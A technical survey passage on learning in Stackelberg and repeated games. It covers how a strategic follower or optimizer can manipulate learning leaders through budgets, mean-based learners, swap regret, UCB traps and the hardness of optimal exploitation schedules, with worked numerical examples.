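One can think of $\zeta$ as the amount of work a job needs, and of $u$ and $v$ as the two players' shares. Both players lose reward if the total differs from $\zeta$, and each dislikes doing its own share. The leader also loses reward for the follower's share, by an amount that depends on a known constant $\beta$.

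If the leader knew $\zeta$ and could choose both numbers, it would pick

$$u^*=\frac{\beta\zeta}{3\beta+2},\qquad v^*=\frac{2\zeta}{3\beta+2}.$$

It can get this outcome without controlling the follower, as Velicheti and colleagues show. It announces a straight-line rule, $u=av+k\zeta$, that passes through this outcome and has a slope at which the follower's cost is lowest at $v^*$. These two requirements give

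$$a=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta},\qquad k=\frac{\beta^2+2\beta-2}{\beta(3\beta+2)}.$$

With $\beta=3/2$ and $\zeta=1$, the rule is $u=1/3-v/3$. The follower does best with $v=4/13$, or about 0.31, and the leader then contributes about 0.23. The leader's cost is 0.46, the lowest possible, and the follower's is 0.31.

### What the follower wants the leader to believe

A leader that doesn't know $\zeta$ uses an estimate $z$ instead, so it reacts with $u=av+kz$. The leader sees the follower's action with random noise, which adds a constant to each player's cost. The formulas below leave out this constant.

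Güçlü and colleagues hold $a$ and $k$ fixed throughout the game. The leader chooses only how to form $z$ from its past observations, and the follower knows the method.

The follower's best response in a single round is $A\zeta+Bz$, where $A=\beta/(\beta^2+1)$ and $B$ is another constant that depends only on $\beta$. If the follower deviates from this by $m$, its cost in that round is

$$Dm^2+q\,(z-z^*)^2,$$

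with

$$D=\frac{\beta^2+1}{\beta^2},\qquad q=\frac{(\beta^2+2\beta-2)^2}{(3\beta+2)^2(\beta^2+1)},\qquad z^*=\frac{\beta(3\beta+2)}{\beta^2+2\beta-2}\,\zeta.$$

The follower immediately loses $Dm^2$ by deviating, but it can move the leader's later estimates towards $z^*$, the value it most wants the leader to believe.

For $\beta=3/2$, the cost is $\frac{13}{9}m^2+\frac{1}{13}(z-3\zeta)^2$. A follower of type 1 therefore wants the leader to believe that its type is 3. The leader would then use the rule $u=1-v/3$, and the follower could do nothing and leave all the work to the leader, at a cost of 0 to the follower and 2 to the leader.

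This follower does better when the leader knows its type. If the leader knew nothing and used $z=0$, the follower's cost would be 0.69, more than twice its cost when the leader knows its type. Velicheti and colleagues study a follower that commits to how accurately it will report its type before it learns that type. By their formula, the follower would commit to reporting truthfully if $\beta$ is above about 0.73, though once it knew its type, it would rather exaggerate. If $\beta$ is below 0.73, $z^*$ and $\zeta$ have opposite signs, and the follower would commit to revealing nothing.

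### Posing as another type

Suppose the leader learns well, meaning that its estimate settles on the type that would honestly produce the actions it sees. A follower of type 1 can then pose as type $1+s$ by deviating by $As$ in every round. With $\beta=3/2$, the deviation adds $\frac{4}{13}s^2$ to the follower's cost per round and reduces the rest of that cost from $\frac{4}{13}$ to $\frac{1}{13}(2-s)^2$. For small $s$, the added cost is quadratic in $s$ but the reduction is roughly linear, so a small enough lie always lowers the follower's total cost.

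Over 10,000 rounds, an honest follower's total cost is 3,077. If we ignore noise and the time the leader needs to learn, lies of different sizes have these effects.

| Follower's total loss from deviating | Type it poses as | Follower's net saving | Leader's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 54 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 163 | 18 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 430 | 175 |
| 492 | 1.40 | 615 | 862 |

The last row shows the best constant lie. In every row, the leader loses 1.75 for each unit the follower gives up by deviating.

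If the leader averages all its observations, the follower can do better by lying more at the start, because early observations affect more estimates. By a rough calculation, its best plan is to act like type 3 at first, like type 1.27 halfway through, and honestly at the end. This reduces its average cost to about 0.21 a round, from 0.25 with the best constant lie.

### The budget

*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (2026) had already studied a leader in this game that explores for a while and then commits to its estimate. The leader's regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$ against a follower that best-responds in every round, but a far-sighted follower may gain by making it grow in proportion to $T$.

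Güçlü and colleagues connect these two cases by giving the follower a manipulation budget $C$, which limits its expected total squared deviation from best response:

$$D\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t^2\le C.$$

Since $Dm_t^2$ is the follower's loss from deviating in round $t$, the budget caps its expected total loss over the game. A follower with a budget of zero always best-responds, while one whose budget grows in proportion to $T$ can keep deviating until the game ends.

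The paper doesn't specify where the budget comes from, but one possible source is limited money. In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) consider restaurants that give discounts to rank higher on a recommendation platform, and no restaurant can afford unlimited discounts. An insurer's audits might also limit manipulation by making large departures from normal behaviour risky. Some outside limit of this kind has to exist, because a patient follower won't restrain itself. In the example, it would willingly give up about 0.05 in every round.

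### How much the leader must lose

Regret here is the leader's extra cost compared with knowing $\zeta$ from the start and facing a follower that best-responds, so it is a form of Stackelberg regret. The main result is that the best regret the leader can guarantee is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C,T\}\}.$$

The logarithm comes from the noise, which the leader has to average out even if the follower is honest. Once the budget $C$ exceeds $\log T$, regret grows in proportion to $C$. Regret stops growing when $C$ reaches the order of $T$, because the follower has no use for a larger budget. The leader's average regret therefore goes to zero only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

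A simple average achieves this rate. If $Y_s$ is the action the leader observed in round $s$, its estimate in round $t$ is

$$z_t=\frac{1}{At}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(Y_s-Bz_s),$$

cut off at the limits of the range of possible types. Subtracting $Bz_s$ removes the effect of the leader's own earlier estimate on the follower's action, and dividing by $A$ converts what remains into a type. The leader doesn't need to know the budget. With $\beta=3/2$, a type of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its total regret against an honest follower is only about 2 over 10,000 rounds.

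A manipulating follower shifts this estimate in proportion to the average of its past deviations. By a standard inequality, the squares of these running averages sum to at most four times the sum of the squared deviations. Lying early therefore helps the follower but cannot raise the leader's regret beyond a fixed multiple of the budget.

### The imitation argument

No other learning method can improve on this rate, because when a leader tells two follower types apart well, one type can profit by posing as the other. The proof is by contradiction.

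1. Take followers of types 1 and $1+s$, and suppose the leader has very low regret against both. Güçlü and colleagues show that regret is at least a constant times the sum of the squared estimation errors and squared deviations. The leader's estimates must then be accurate, and neither follower can be deviating much.
2. The follower of type 1 can copy the other by adding $As$ to the other's deviations. The leader then sees the same actions as it would from type $1+s$, and its estimates settle near $1+s$.
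3. If $s$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{C/T}$, the copying fits the budget, since it loses the follower an amount of order $Ts^2$, or $C$. The follower gains an amount of order $Ts$, or $\sqrt{CT}$, which is larger.
4. The follower of type 1 was therefore not doing as well as it could, which contradicts the assumption that it responds nearly optimally. So the leader's regret against at least one of the two types must be of order $C$.

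This version covers budgets up to order $T$. Amin and colleagues used a similar argument about a high-value buyer that can copy a low-value one, but here the budget limits how far apart the two types can be. The result still holds if the follower isn't perfectly rational and its total cost exceeds the lowest possible by a small multiple of $\sqrt{CT}$.

The logarithmic part needs a separate proof because the follower's deviations depend on its type and could reveal it. Güçlü and colleagues show that the leader gains information from an observation only to the extent that its estimate is wrong or the follower deviates, and both add to the leader's regret. Identifying the type precisely enough takes information of order $\log T$, so the leader must incur regret of the same order.

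### Correcting for exaggeration

A leader that expects exaggeration could scale its estimate down. In the example with $\beta=3/2$, suppose it divides its average by 1.37. A follower of type 1 that must tell the same lie every round then does best by posing as type 1.37, so the leader correctly estimates its type as 1.

The leader's extra cost falls from 0.086 to 0.062 a round. Some remains because the follower's distorted actions hurt the leader even when the leader interprets them correctly. The follower's cost is 0.35, compared with 0.31 if both sides had been honest. The follower still has to exaggerate, because otherwise the leader would take it for type 0.73 and the follower's cost would be 0.40.

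The lower bound holds for every way of forming the estimate, including this one, but only under the fixed incentive rule. It leaves open whether a leader could do better by also changing $a$ and $k$ to make exaggeration less attractive.

### Why a bandit leader is easier to manipulate

A follower gives up far less reward to manipulate the UCB leader in Yu and Chen's two-by-two game than to manipulate the incentive designer, because the UCB leader mostly stops playing $a_1$. Over 100,000 rounds, the follower gives up less than 90 in total, and the leader loses more than 10,000 compared with the equilibrium. The incentive designer observes the follower's action in every round, and each honest action moves its estimate back towards the truth, so the follower has to keep giving up reward to keep the estimate wrong.

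*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measured manipulation in a similar way, by adding up how much an adversary changes the rewards over the whole game, and research on bandits has used this kind of measure since. In one of the paper's examples, a bot repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. Changing rewards in only the first $\log T$ or so rounds can make a standard algorithm abandon its best action.

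One remedy is to run several copies of the learning algorithm, some of which act rarely and so encounter only a small share of the false rewards. The regret then grows in proportion to the total corruption, up to factors that depend on the number of actions and the logarithm of $T$. The learner doesn't need to know the total corruption in advance.

Feng and colleagues find that ordinary UCB is robust if each action belongs to a seller that can change only its own reward. With $K$ actions and a total budget of $B$, the regret is of order $\max\{B,K\ln T\}$. Each seller's best strategy is to spend its whole budget the first time the leader tries its action. The result requires that nobody can lower the reward of the leader's best action, but Yu and Chen's follower does lower it.

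### When manipulation helps the leader

Some manipulation can reduce the leader's regret if its learning rule is biased. Güçlü and colleagues give an example with $\beta=3/2$ in which the type is either 1 or −1. The leader uses only its latest observation and doesn't divide by $A$, so its next estimate is $Y_t-Bz_t$. Against an honest follower, this estimate averages 0.46 times the true type. The follower wants the estimate to be three times the true type, so some manipulation moves it closer to the true type.

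With noise of 0.3, the leader's average regret in a long game depends on the budget as follows.

| Follower's budget per round | Leader's regret per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.1457 |
| 0.0012 | 0.1461 |
| 0.01 | 0.1546 |
| No limit | 0.1701 |

The leader benefits most when the follower's budget is about 0.0003 a round, and manipulation begins to hurt the leader above about 0.0012. Without a limit, the follower would give up about 0.024 a round, roughly twenty times that second figure. The largest benefit to the leader is only about 4, out of a total regret of 1,461 over 10,000 rounds. Against an honest follower, the leader could eliminate almost all of that regret by using the simple average instead.

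With $\beta=2$, manipulation hurts the leader from the start, although it still moves the estimate towards the true type. When the leader underestimates the type, the follower already does a larger share of the work than the leader wants, and the follower's deviation increases that share further.

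## A follower that changes its responses to exploit the learning rule

Against the bandit leaders discussed so far, the follower used the same response rule in every round. A follower that knows the leader's algorithm can also change its rule partway through and benefit while the leader still relies on rewards from before the change.

Most research on this question concerns games in which both players move at the same time. In that research, the exploiting player is the "optimizer" or even the "leader", and the learner is the "follower", which reverses the usage so far. The terms "exploiting player" and "learner" avoid this confusion.

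### A free item that becomes expensive

The idea arose in auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller that offers an item each round to a buyer that is learning how to bid. Here the buyer is the learner, and the seller exploits it. The paper cites evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing are largely consistent with no-regret learning.

Suppose the item's value to the buyer varies at random, and is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The buyer knows the value before it bids and learns separately for each value. No fixed price earns the seller more than 1/4 a round. The seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

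- At a value of 1, the buyer bids 1 throughout, because it never pays more than the item is worth.
- At a value of 1/2, it gains 1/2 a round in the first half and loses 1/2 a round in the second. Its total from bidding 1 reaches zero only at the very end, so it also bids 1 throughout.
- At a value of 1/4, it gains 1/4 a round and then loses 3/4 a round. Its total reaches zero two thirds of the way through the game, and it stops bidding.

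Between the halfway point and the two-thirds point, the buyer pays 1 in every round. After that, it pays 1 in half of the remaining rounds. The seller earns $T/6$ in each of these two periods, for a total of $T/3$ instead of $T/4$. Braverman and colleagues prove that with a larger menu of bids, the seller can take almost the item's entire value, which here averages 1/2 a round.

A buyer that never bids above its value is safer but can still overpay. Suppose the seller accepts only bids of 1/2 in the first third of the game, then also accepts bids of 1/4, and the winner pays its bid. Once the seller accepts 1/4, a buyer with a value of 1 would gain more per round from that bid, but the bid's total gain over the game catches up with that of 1/2 only in the last round. The buyer therefore bids 1/2 throughout, and the seller earns about 0.29 a round.

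### Learners that go by past totals

Both schemes work against any learner that Braverman and colleagues call mean-based. Let $\sigma_a(t)$ be the total reward that action $a$ would have earned in the first $t$ rounds. A learner is mean-based if, whenever

$$\sigma_a(t)<\sigma_{a'}(t)-\gamma T$$

for some other action $a'$, it plays $a$ with a probability of at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ goes to zero as the game gets longer. In other words, it rarely plays an action whose past total is well behind.

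Common versions of EXP3 are mean-based, even though they have to estimate these totals. Multiplicative weights, or Hedge, is mean-based too. It uses the same kind of weighting for the case where the learner sees the rewards of all its actions.

Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer doesn't know the seller's plan, so continuing to pay more than the item is worth may not be as foolish as it looks. The expensive rounds could be an anomaly, after which the item becomes cheap again.

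### Build up a total, then switch

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the same kind of switch can benefit the exploiting player in ordinary games, where the learner has no private value. In the following version of the paper's example, the exploiting player picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the learner's reward first, then the exploiting player's.

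| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The exploiting player wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but no fixed mixture of rows makes this profitable. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the exploiting player loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average against Right, because it loses 2 whenever it plays Top. Its best fixed commitment therefore earns 0.

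Now suppose the follower plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the learner always plays the column with the highest past total.

| Rounds | Row | Column | Learner's totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Exploiting player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

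After the switch, Mid is the learner's best column, but its total is so far behind that it catches up only in the last round. The exploiting player averages 0.9 a round and would average closer to 1 if the 0.1 in the table were smaller. It plays each row half the time, as in an even mixture, but in an order that ensures the learner never plays Right against Top.

The learner has no external regret. It gained 500 from Left, then lost it, and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0. A real mean-based learner shifts its probabilities gradually when two totals are close, so the exploiting player needs a long game to get near these figures.

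By changing its responses, the follower can earn more than it would from a fixed mixture only if it moves the learner from one action to another. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's past totals as a position on a map, divided into regions according to which action has the highest total. The follower's choices move the learner across this map. While the learner stays in one region, a sequence of different choices earns no more than a fixed mixture in the same proportions. In the three-by-three game used to illustrate Follower's Best Manipulation, for example, the follower could answer $a_3$ with $b_2$ for three quarters of the game and then with $b_1$. It would average 0.775, the same as if it mixed the two responses in those proportions throughout.

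### Swap regret

In the three-column game, the learner never asks whether Right was a good choice in the rounds when it played Right. Swap regret does ask this, separately for each action. Let $r_t(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and let $\pi$ be a rule that replaces each action by some action, possibly the same one. Then

$$R_{swap}(T)=\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t(\pi(a_t))-r_t(a_t)\right].$$

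External regret covers only rules that replace every action with the same one. In the example, replacing Right with Mid and keeping Left would have earned the learner 1 more in each of the last 4,500 rounds, so its swap regret is 4,500.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the exploiting player can't earn more in the long run than it would from its best fixed commitment. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the frequencies with which the exploiting player chose each row form a mixture. If swap regret is low, Right must be close to the learner's best reply to that mixture. The exploiting player could then have committed to the same mixture, so it earned no more in those rounds than it could have from a commitment. The same holds for every other action.

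Under mild assumptions, the exploiting player can earn close to its commitment value against any no-regret learner by playing a slightly adjusted version of its best mixture in every round. It can't earn more in zero-sum games, or if the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only swap that external regret leaves out is exchanging the two, and the regret for that exchange is the sum of the regrets for replacing each action with the other separately. Any algorithm with low external regret therefore also has low swap regret.

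Hartline explains how a learner can build a no-swap-regret algorithm from an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The learner runs one copy of the ordinary algorithm for each action, and each copy recommends probabilities for all the actions. The learner picks its overall probabilities so that the chance of consulting the copy for an action equals the chance of playing that action. Each copy then learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner plays that copy's action. In the three-column game, the copy for Right has little history when the learner first turns to Right, so it soon learns that Mid gives higher rewards. A learner that sees only its own rewards can combine this construction with EXP3's reward estimates.

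This protection may take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner loses only a small $\varepsilon$ by playing Left instead of Right against Up, but the exploiting player gains 1. The commitment value is 0, because a best-responding learner never plays Left against Up. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner's swap regret must fall to 0.001 a round to limit the exploiting player's gain to 0.1 a round. The general bound Hartline gives for a learner that sees all its rewards guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds.

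Swap regret in this form is also not enough when the learner has private information that changes between rounds. In the free-item auction, the buyer with a value of 1/2 should have bid as it did with a value of 1/4, because it stopped bidding earlier at that value. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that also has no regret for not bidding as it would have with a lower value. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can't earn more than it would by setting the best fixed price.

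### When the exploiting player moves second

In Yu and Chen's game, the follower sees the leader's action before responding. Deng and colleagues' theorem appears to carry over to this game, though this is an inference from their result that they don't state. We can treat the follower's move in each round as a plan that assigns a response to every action the leader might take. The two players then in effect move at the same time, and a fixed commitment is a fixed response rule, which may be random.

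A follower facing a leader with no swap regret therefore can't earn more than the value of the follower's best response rule, whether or not that rule is randomised. This requires calculating the leader's regret by applying the follower's current rule to the alternative actions, instead of holding the observed response fixed. A bandit algorithm with no swap regret meets this requirement because it works with the rewards that each action would actually have brought. Hartline notes that games with several stages can need stronger conditions, but the leader here moves only once per round and has no private information.

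The leader can therefore still be manipulated in all the ways described for fixed rules. In the first two-by-two game, the follower's best rule already earns 1, the highest reward in the game. In the game where randomising raised the follower's reward from 0.3 to almost 0.80, the limit is 0.80. The leader has only two actions in both games, so EXP3 is enough to keep the follower within these limits.

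If the leader is mean-based and has three actions, a follower that changes its rule can earn more than the limit, as in the following invented game. Each cell gives the leader's reward and then the follower's.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.81, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 |

A follower with a fixed response rule can get at most 0.5 a round, the same as it gets by best-responding. Its reward is 1 at $(a_2,b_1)$, but if it answers $a_2$ with $b_1$ more than half the time, the leader prefers $a_3$.

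Now suppose the follower changes its rule twice in 10,000 rounds, and the leader always plays the action with the highest past total.

1. For 5,000 rounds, the follower answers $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. The leader plays $a_1$, and the follower earns 2,500. The totals for the three actions are then 4,050, 4,000 and 2,000.
2. For 100 rounds, it answers both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. The follower earns nothing, but the total for $a_2$ rises to 4,080 and overtakes that for $a_1$.
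3. For the last 4,900 rounds, it answers $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. The leader stays with $a_2$ and earns nothing, while the follower earns 4,900. The total for $a_3$ climbs only to 4,000 by the end.

The follower earns 7,400 instead of 5,000, and the leader earns about 4,080 instead of 8,100. The follower gives up almost no reward by making $a_2$ look attractive in the first stage, because the leader plays $a_2$ only in occasional trials. The leader's external regret is again zero, since no single action would have earned it more than 4,080. But it would have earned about 1,945 more by playing $a_3$ whenever it played $a_2$. A leader with no swap regret would avoid this loss, and the follower could then do no better in the long run than best-respond.

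### Trapping a UCB learner

UCB is more exposed in principle, because its guarantee covers only rewards whose averages stay constant, so even the result for two actions doesn't apply to it. *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, from July 2026, proposes a two-phase plan. In the "honeypot" phase, the exploiting player makes one of the learner's actions give high rewards. In the "trap" phase, it switches to the choice that earns it the most while the learner keeps playing that action.

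In its main test game, the exploiting player has two choices, here called generous and selfish. Each cell gives the learner's reward, then the exploiting player's.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Selfish | 0.45, 1 | 0.55, 0 |

After about 1,000 generous rounds, the exploiting player becomes selfish. Action 2 now gives the learner a higher reward than action 1, but the learner has tried it only once and received 0. Action 2's index therefore consists only of the exploration bonus, which is about 0.58 because the learner uses a bonus about a seventh of the standard size. The learner doesn't try action 2 again until the average for action 1 falls from 1 to about 0.57, which takes 3,526 rounds.

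Once the learner escaped, the exploiting player went back to the best fixed mixture. It earned about 150,000 over 200,000 rounds, compared with 95,000 for a player that used this mixture from the start. This comparison is weak because the mixture, which is selfish in 10 out of 11 rounds, leaves the learner exactly indifferent between its actions. In theory the learner then picks action 1 and the exploiting player earns about 182,000, but in the simulation the learner often picked action 2. A player that was selfish in only 85 per cent of rounds would give the learner a clear reason to prefer action 1, and by a rough calculation would earn about 170,000 without any deception.

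The trap also fails the paper's test for a profit over the commitment value. The exploiting player earns 1/11 more than that value in each trapped round and 10/11 less in each honeypot round. To make up that loss, the trap would have to last ten times as long as the honeypot phase, but it lasted only about three and a half times as long.

In random games with ten actions each, the plan earned about 2,100 over 20,000 rounds, compared with 9,900 for the fixed commitment. In security games, the plan and the commitment earned almost the same. The learner's bonus was ten times as large in these games, and the learner left the trap after two rounds. In the main test game, a learner that watched for sudden drops in reward and reset its averages escaped after three rounds, and the plan's gain disappeared.

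### Imperfect advice about the learner

These schemes assume that the exploiting player knows the learner's payoffs and how it learns. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study a player that has only a prediction, such as a guess at the learner's payoffs or a program that simulates its behaviour. They judge a prediction by how much the exploiting player would lose by choosing its commitment based on that prediction.

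Earlier work showed that finding a nearly optimal commitment against some mean-based learners can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the exploiting player's actions. A simulator of the learner can help because, unlike a real learner, it can be restarted for every test. Handina and colleagues prove that with an accurate enough simulator, the number of interactions grows only polynomially, even counting those with the simulator.

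A prediction that may be wrong is harder to use. In one example, the learner plays the action that the exploiting player wants as long as the exploiting player chooses its first action at least two thirds of the time. The predicted threshold is 70 per cent, and following it earns the exploiting player 0.30 a round instead of the best possible 0.33. If the prediction had been 63 per cent, following it would have made the learner switch actions, and the exploiting player would have lost 3.7 a round.

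The exploiting player can check the prediction by trying a mixture on each side of it, say 65 and 75 per cent. If the learner responds differently to the two, the true threshold lies between them. In two-by-two games, such a check lets the exploiting player earn nearly its commitment value when the prediction is good and still have no regret when it is bad. The check requires the learner to have low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of play, since otherwise its response to a short test may reveal little.

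Handina and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both in all larger games against every no-regret learner. Checking a prediction can also take about as many rounds as finding the commitment without a prediction. Their weaker guarantee is that an exploiting player who knows roughly how quickly the learner adapts can do at least as well as in some outcome that two no-regret learners might reach together, and sometimes better.

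### Why the best schedule is hard to find

Even a player with perfect knowledge may be unable to find the most profitable schedule efficiently. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved this for learners that use multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. Their exploiting player knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule, and may randomise in every round. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain constant amount per round of the best schedule.

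The proof turns a hard network problem, finding a large set of points in which no two are linked, into a game. The exploiting player earns a reward only by "harvesting" a point while the learner plays that point's payout action. The learner also has alarm actions for the points and links, and the exploiting player earns nothing while the learner plays one of these.

1. A long setup phase lowers the past total of every payout action to −100 and of every alarm to −150. A neutral action stays at 0.
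2. The exploiting player activates a point for 150 rounds. This raises the total of its payout action to 50 and the alarms for the point and its links to 0.
3. It harvests the point for 50 rounds and earns about 1 in each. Every harvest lowers the payout action's total by 1, until it is back at 0.

If the exploiting player later activates a neighbouring point, the alarm for the link between the two points rises to 150 and stays above the neighbour's payout action. The player can therefore profit only from points that aren't linked to one another, so a nearly optimal schedule would reveal a large set of such points. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that mixing or interleaving these steps doesn't avoid the problem.

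The result concerns the hardest games, which were built for the purpose and have more actions as the number of rounds grows. It doesn't imply that a typical game is hard, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier. In small games such as the three-column one, a profitable schedule can be worked out by hand.

An exploiting player can also do harm without finding the best schedule. It can easily compute its best fixed commitment or, if it is a follower that moves second, its best response rule. Computational hardness protects the learner only from the additional losses that a nearly optimal schedule would cause in some games. An algorithm with no swap regret limits those losses in every game of this kind, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.
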